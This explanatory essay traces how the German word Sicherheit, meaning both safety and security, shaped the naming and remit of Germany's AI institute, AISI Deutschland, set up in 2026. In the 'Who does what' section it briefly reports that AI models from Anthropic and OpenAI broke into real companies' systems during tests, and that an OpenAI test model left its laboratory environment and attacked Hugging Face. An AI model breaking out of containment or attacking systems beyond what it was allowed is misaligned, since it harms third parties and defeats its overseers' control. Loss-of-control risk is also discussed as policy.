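In the first four rows, the added word shows whether Sicherheit means safety or security. Funktionale Sicherheit, for example, is the German counterpart of the Japanese engineering term kinō anzen. Adding "KI", the German abbreviation for AI, clarifies much less, because an AI system can both cause accidents and come under attack. The Bundestag's *Drucksache 21/968*, a set of questions that members of parliament put to the government in July 2025, uses KI-Sicherheitsforschung in connection with AI that acts on its own. An English speaker would probably say "AI safety research" there.

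German nuclear engineers use Sicherheit for protection from accidents and a second noun, Sicherung, for protection from sabotage and theft. These terms are closer to the English pair than the French or Spanish nuclear terms are. But outside nuclear power a Sicherung is a fuse, and Datensicherung is the usual word for a backup, so "KI-Sicherung" would sound like a backup of an AI system.

Germany's cybersecurity agency, founded in 1991, is the Bundesamt für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik (BSI), literally the "Federal Office for Sicherheit in Information Technology". Its English name is the Federal Office for Information Security. Since 2021 it has had a branch in Saarbrücken with about 30 staff and two AI units, according to slides by Kühn (2025), in *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben*. One unit is called "Sicherheit in der Künstlichen Intelligenz",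 and the other works on evaluation methods and consumer protection.

When the BSI's staff write in English, they tend to use "secure". On an English page about its AI work, the BSI translates "sicherer" as "secure" in the title of a document on the use of AI, although one of the systems it mentions is traffic sign recognition, where a simple mistake can cause an accident. The same page has the phrase "safety- and security-critical domains", so the writers know the distinction. The Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which supervises markets such as telecommunications, also uses "security". A month before the government made it responsible for safety, the agency wrote in an English text on its new role under the EU's AI Act that the law creates "greater transparency and security" in the use of AI (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026).

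DLR, the German aerospace research centre, translated *Sicherheit* differently. The English name of its Institut für KI-Sicherheit uses both "safety" and "security", as the title of DLR's *The Institute for AI Safety and Security* shows. The institute needs both words because it works on standards-compliant AI, cybersecurity and self-driving vehicles. The government later faced the same translation problem, in 2026, and solved it the same way.

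"Sicherheit" is ambiguous without a qualifier, as in a survey of more than 500 companies that the BSI ran with the TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection bodies. According to the press release, *Nur jedes zehnte Unternehmen gegen KI-gestützte Angriffe gerüstet*, 52% of the companies that use AI test their applications for "Sicherheit und andere Kriterien" (Sicherheit and other criteria) before using them. This could mean they test whether the applications resist attackers, whether they avoid dangerous mistakes, or both. The survey is mainly about cyberattacks, which favours the first reading. But the question belongs to a group about protecting the company's own use of AI, and the most common measure in that group, at 67%, is quality control and human checking of critical results, which mostly catches errors.

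German writers can also borrow the English words. When the government decided to set up the institute in June 2026, the news agency dpa wrote that the institute would look at both "KI-Security" and "KI-Safety" (Rhein-Zeitung, *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse*). dpa had to define both terms for its readers. In everyday German, "die Security" usually means the guards at a concert or a shop, and "Safety" is a specialist term.

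### Proposals before the decision

The German government agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to support the creation of AI safety institutes, but took more than two years to decide to set up its own. In *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) count the decision as fulfilling that promise. The Seoul text, as they quote it, uses only the term "AI safety". By the time Germany acted, Britain had switched to "security", and the German groups that wanted an institute had to choose which English word to use.

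KIRA, a non-profit centre for AI risks and impacts, registered its campaign with the German parliament on 26 March 2025, six weeks after Britain renamed its institute. The campaign asks for an "AI Security Institute" modelled on those in other countries. It would be an independent scientific body that studies AI-related threats to national security and has no regulatory role.

Another position paper from 2025 in the parliament's lobbying register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2504300001*, describes the British institute's change of name. It leaves both English names untranslated and in quotation marks, because the obvious German translation is the same for both. It uses "KI-Sicherheits-Institut" for the proposed German body, a name that could translate either British one.

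Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), the University of Oxford, the University of Freiburg and the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security preferred the older English word, "safety". *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*, from the trustworthy AI research initiative CERTAIN, presents their concept for a "German AI Safety Institute", or DAISI. Kevin Baum, one of the researchers, warned against building another centre. He wanted a "roof" connecting standards bodies, AI companies, industry, universities and agencies such as the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur.

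The KI Bundesverband, an association of German AI companies, also asked for an "AI Safety Institut", in a paper it sent to members of parliament and ministries on 7 May 2026, according to the parliament's Lobbyregister (2026). The institute was meant to prepare for cyberattacks, which engineers would call security. A few weeks later Bitkom, a much larger association with more than 2,300 member companies from the digital economy, asked for an "AI Security Institut", also with cyberattacks as a main concern.

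### From the National Security Council to Berlin

On 8 June 2026 the National Security Council decided to create the institute. The council's German name, Nationaler Sicherheitsrat, contains the same Sicherheit as KI-Sicherheitsinstitut. Chancellor Friedrich Merz chairs the council, which his government founded in 2025 to respond quickly to crises and threats. At the same meeting the council discussed the Middle East and ordered a review of the laws on supplying the population and the armed forces in an emergency. The introduction to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) conflates the two decisions and says the new AI institute will review the emergency laws.

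The institute's stated aim was narrower than its later name. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* describes this aim as assessing how advanced AI models affect cybersecurity in Germany, and Pralle and colleagues also read the decision as mainly about cybersecurity. The immediate concern was Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that had found software weaknesses, some unnoticed for decades, and that the German government could not access at first. Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, wanted world-class experts who could quickly test models like Mythos and advise the government on them, and he cited the British institute as an example to follow.

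The institute still had no name in the dpa report in the Rhein-Zeitung. It was to begin as a "virtual" institution, using the staff and expertise of the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur, and to cover both security and safety. A permanent location was to follow in a second step.

This joint core was running by early August, according to a spokesperson for the digital ministry. On 31 August the digital and interior ministries announced the start of AISI Deutschland in a joint statement. dpa-AFX noted that there was no ceremony or photo call. The ministries gave the institute the job of assessing the opportunities and risks of AI models for Germany, strengthening the country's resilience, advising the government, and working with "European and transatlantic partners" on common standards.

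The institute started in Berlin. Saarland, Bavaria and several members of parliament had campaigned for other places. The BSI already had its AI units in Saarbrücken and its headquarters in Bonn, so choosing either city would have tied the institute more closely to the security side. The government reportedly chose Berlin to be near the ministries, and has not settled the location for the second phase.

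### One institute and four names

The German press mostly writes KI-Sicherheitsinstitut. English writers have used at least four names, sometimes two in one article.

dpa's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026), from the agency's English service, went with "safety" the day after the decision. The Decoder put "AI Safety Institute" in its headline and "AI Security Institute" in the first sentence below it. Tech Policy Press' *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, published three days after the launch, does the reverse, with "Security" in the headline and "the AI safety institute's mandate" in the text. A conference in Berlin announced a panel called "Building a German AI Security Institute" with a vice-president of the Bundesnetzagentur, the agency that handles safety, as AIDAQ's *Dr Daniela Brönstrup* shows.

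| Name | Who used it in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| AI Safety Institute | dpa's English service; The Decoder's headline; the KI Bundesverband, with the German spelling "Institut" |
| AI Security Institute | Bitkom; KIRA; The Decoder's text; Tech Policy Press' headline; AIDAQ |
| AI Security and Safety Institute | dpa-AFX, reporting the ministries' announcement |
| AI Safety and Security Institute | Pralle and colleagues |
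| KI-Sicherheitsinstitut | Rhein-Zeitung; dpa-AFX; Bitkom's press release |

The last two English names differ only in word order. Writers in English may have reversed the ministries' version because "safety and security" is the more usual order in English, as in the EU's code of practice. *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (invest-in.berlin, 2026), a business portal's summary of the government's announcement, has the full double name in the text but only "Safety" in the headline.

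Some of the variation comes from translation. The Rhein-Zeitung's article calls the British model "das britische KI-Sicherheitsinstitut". A reader cannot tell from this that Britain had renamed the institute 16 months earlier, and a translator has to look up the English name. Euro Security's *Germany establishes centre of excellence for AI security*, which follows much the same sequence of points in English, uses "AI security" for the German body and the old name, "British AI Safety Institute", for its model. Bitkom avoided the problem in its press release of 9 June by using "KI-Sicherheitsinstitut" as the heading and then "AI Security Institute" and "DE-AISI" as the name.

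Germany's own name for its institute, AISI Deutschland, is almost entirely an English abbreviation, much as Japan's is an English phrase in Japanese script. The abbreviation matches the British and Japanese ones, and its S can stand for either "safety" or "security". The government could also have called the institute KI-Sicherheitsinstitut and chosen either word for its English name, because *Sicherheit* means both.

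The order of events gives some support to the explanation that an institute's name depends on its host. By June, before the institute had a name, the government had chosen the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur to run it and had announced that it would cover both kinds of Sicherheit. The double name came twelve weeks later and describes that arrangement. If the council's concern with cybersecurity had determined the name, the obvious choice would have been "AI Security Institute", which Bitkom had already proposed. If the German language had determined it, the name would not have needed separate English words for the two meanings.

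### Who does what

The BSI handles security, which dpa-AFX explains as protecting an AI system and its data from attack and misuse. The Bundesnetzagentur handles safety, which covers unintended faults. dpa-AFX's examples are a self-driving vehicle that detects an obstacle too late and a medical AI that misses a tumour on an X-ray. The June report gave a milder example, a system that suggests a horror film to someone who asked for a children's film. Nobody in these examples intends the harm, so the division between the two agencies follows the intent test almost exactly.

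dpa-AFX also admits that it is not always possible to draw the line in individual cases. Its example is the admission by Anthropic and OpenAI that their models had broken into the computer systems of real companies during tests, which nobody had planned. The developers did not intend the harm, so by intent this is a safety failure and would belong to the Bundesnetzagentur. The direction test gives the same answer, because the AI system harmed the outside world. But the event was a break-in, and the people who know how to investigate a break-in work at the BSI.

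In practice, the BSI has taken up at least one such case. According to *Bundesregierung*, a report by the German technology site mobiFlip on the government's answers to parliament in late October, the BSI examined the July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI test model left its laboratory environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The BSI therefore seems to take cases based on the kind of event, here a computer attack, rather than on whether anybody intended it. Leaving such a case to the agency that deals with missed tumours would be odd, whatever the definitions require.

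It is harder to say which agency would be responsible if an AI system helped someone make a biological weapon. dpa-AFX mentions misuse under security, so on paper it would be the BSI. But the BSI works on information security, and someone can get instructions for growing a pathogen from a chatbot without attacking any computer. Such misuse is no closer to the Bundesnetzagentur's field. The British institute could place it under "security" because the British government used the word to mean serious deliberate harm, whereas the German division ties "security" to cybersecurity.

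Loss of control does not clearly belong to either agency. invest-in.berlin reports that the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur are jointly examining leading models, mainly for their cyber capabilities and increasingly over concerns about loss of control. Alexander Dobrindt, the interior minister, also stressed that AI must stay controllable. Loss of control has thus become part of the institute's work without a decision on whether it counts as safety or security, and an institute with both words in its name does not need to decide.

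A discriminatory hiring system is another difficult case. If nobody intended the discrimination, it is a safety problem, and the Bundesnetzagentur has to deal with such systems anyway as an authority under the AI Act. One of the main disputes about the institute's long-term work is whether it should deal with them.

### Copying Britain

In Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), the association proposes four subjects:

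- the ability of AI models to carry out cyberattacks;
- misuse of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction;
- the risk of losing control of AI systems;
- mass manipulation.

The institute should deal with these so far as they affect Germany's national security and sovereignty. Bitkom wants other bodies to deal with employment, consumer protection, data protection, AI ethics, German competitiveness and data centres.

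Bitkom says the institute should follow the British one as closely as possible, but its list of subjects differs a little from the one Peter Kyle gave in Munich. Bitkom leaves out fraud and child sexual abuse, which Kyle included, and names mass manipulation as a separate subject, which he did not. Like Kyle, it lists loss of control alongside weapons and cyberattacks, so its "Security" also covers a harm that nobody intends. Although Bitkom uses "Security" for the institute, it proposes that the digital ministry host it, with the interior and defence ministries and the chancellery involved but not in charge.

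Bitkom wants the German institute to work like the British one, and is more precise about this than about the meaning of Sicherheit. It says the institute should test models under controlled conditions, write regular assessments for the ministries and the National Security Council, and do research good enough to publish at leading conferences. Bitkom argues that AI companies voluntarily give the British institute access to unreleased models because they benefit from its expertise. It wants at least 100 million euros for the German institute's first two years and at least 75 million a year after that, but would release the money only as the institute hires top people.

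The DFKI researchers want a much wider remit. According to Tech Policy Press, their institute would also examine how employers, hospitals, public offices and the police use AI, and would deal with ethical questions, data privacy and human control over AI systems. This is close to what the Japanese institute includes in sēfuti. The researchers used the word "Safety" for this wider remit, while Bitkom used "Security" for its narrower one. The KI Bundesverband is an exception, because it used "Safety" but wanted preparation for cyberattacks.

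Bitkom's narrow list has a practical advantage over the wide one. An institute that examines hiring software, hospital systems and police tools would repeat work that regulators already do, and it would need many kinds of experts. These systems already affect people every day, but that is mainly an argument for good regulators, which Germany needs in any case. It is a weaker argument for giving the work to a small team whose main purpose is to test the most advanced models.

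### Biological and loss-of-control risks

The government has not chosen between these proposals. In an analysis revised in October 2026, Pralle and colleagues describe a remit that has grown with each statement. The council's decision was mainly about cybersecurity, and the core of the institute then came to cover both security and safety. Thomas Jarzombek, a parliamentary state secretary, spoke of a broader institute, and the digital ministry has since announced a second phase with more subjects and more staff. The institute is also to look at the opportunities of AI and share relevant findings with companies and civil society. These statements do not define the limits of the remit.

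According to Pralle and colleagues, the German proposals for a scientific institute would extend its work beyond cybersecurity to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and to loss of control, a focus comparable to the British institute's. The AI Act sets special duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Pralle and colleagues argue that testing only these models would be too narrow for a body concerned with national security, because a specialised model can be just as dangerous. Their example is a genome language model, which learns from genetic sequences instead of sentences and could help somebody design a dangerous pathogen.

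They also explain why Germany still needs its own institute despite EU supervision. The AI Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the Union's market and by harm that can spread widely, so the definition is not aimed at threats to one country in particular. National security remains the responsibility of each member state. Until Germany can test models itself, it depends on what foreign institutes are willing to share.

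Pralle and colleagues themselves warn that a very wide understanding of frontier AI could overstretch the institute, and they admit that the frontier is difficult to define. By late October the BSI was in contact with Anthropic about Mythos, the model that helped to prompt the institute's creation, but had not tested it, according to mobiFlip. The institute may therefore not be ready to take on pathogens as well.

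But the hardest part of testing is often getting access to the model, and the same access would allow tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Testing for biological weapons would mainly require a few specialists, and it isn't clear that either agency has them. On balance, the case for including biological weapons and loss of control seems strong, because both could do far more damage than the faults in the ministries' examples and no other German body has the task of testing frontier models for them.

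### Regulators inside a body that does not regulate

Uncertainty about the remit could keep the institute from getting access to unreleased models. Pralle and colleagues argue that a company deciding whether to show the institute such a model will want to know whether it is dealing with scientists or with a future regulator. The government describes AISI Deutschland as non-regulatory, but both agencies at its core have enforcement powers, the BSI on information security and the Bundesnetzagentur under the AI Act. A developer might fear that the Bundesnetzagentur would use what it learned through the institute to ask the European Commission to act against the company. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute might share only general findings with the two agencies, and nothing about individual developers.

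That would be awkward now, because the staff who would have to keep the secrets belong to the agencies that should not learn them. The division between security and safety therefore explains the institute's name well but may not last. Bitkom and Pralle et al. both favour a limited company owned by the federal government and separate from the two agencies. A law could also exempt it from a rule that prevents federally funded bodies from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. Germany already has a company of this kind, SPRIND, which funds high-risk innovation. In July 2026 the government told parliament that it could not yet say what legal form the institute would have.

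A company would need a registered name, so the question of the institute's name might come up again. If the BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur no longer ran it jointly, the main organisational reason for having both English words in the name would disappear.

### The institute in autumn 2026

For now the government uses both words. In its answers to parliament in late October, it listed expanding the "AI Safety and Security Institute" among its measures against AI risks, along with common standards and reliable testing methods. It does not plan a separate report on the overall risks of generative AI.

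mobiFlip's headline on these answers mentions 250 million euros for "sichere KI". An English reader could take this for a large budget for AI safety, several times what Bitkom wants for the institute each year. In fact up to 250 million euros is available for a framework contract on "sichere und souveräne" AI platform services, where "secure and sovereign" would be the natural translation. The money is not for the institute.

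On 2 November, as the government's annual digital summit began in Berlin, the broadcaster ZDF described the "KI-Sicherheitsinstitut AISI" as still being set up. In *Auf der Suche nach einem "einfacheren" Regelwerk für KI*, Henrich (2026) spoke to Franziska Weindauer of the TÜV AI.Lab, which develops tests and certificates for AI systems. She welcomed the institute but saw clear gaps in state supervision of frontier AI, and called for international rules. AISI Deutschland cannot close those gaps as long as it has no regulatory powers.
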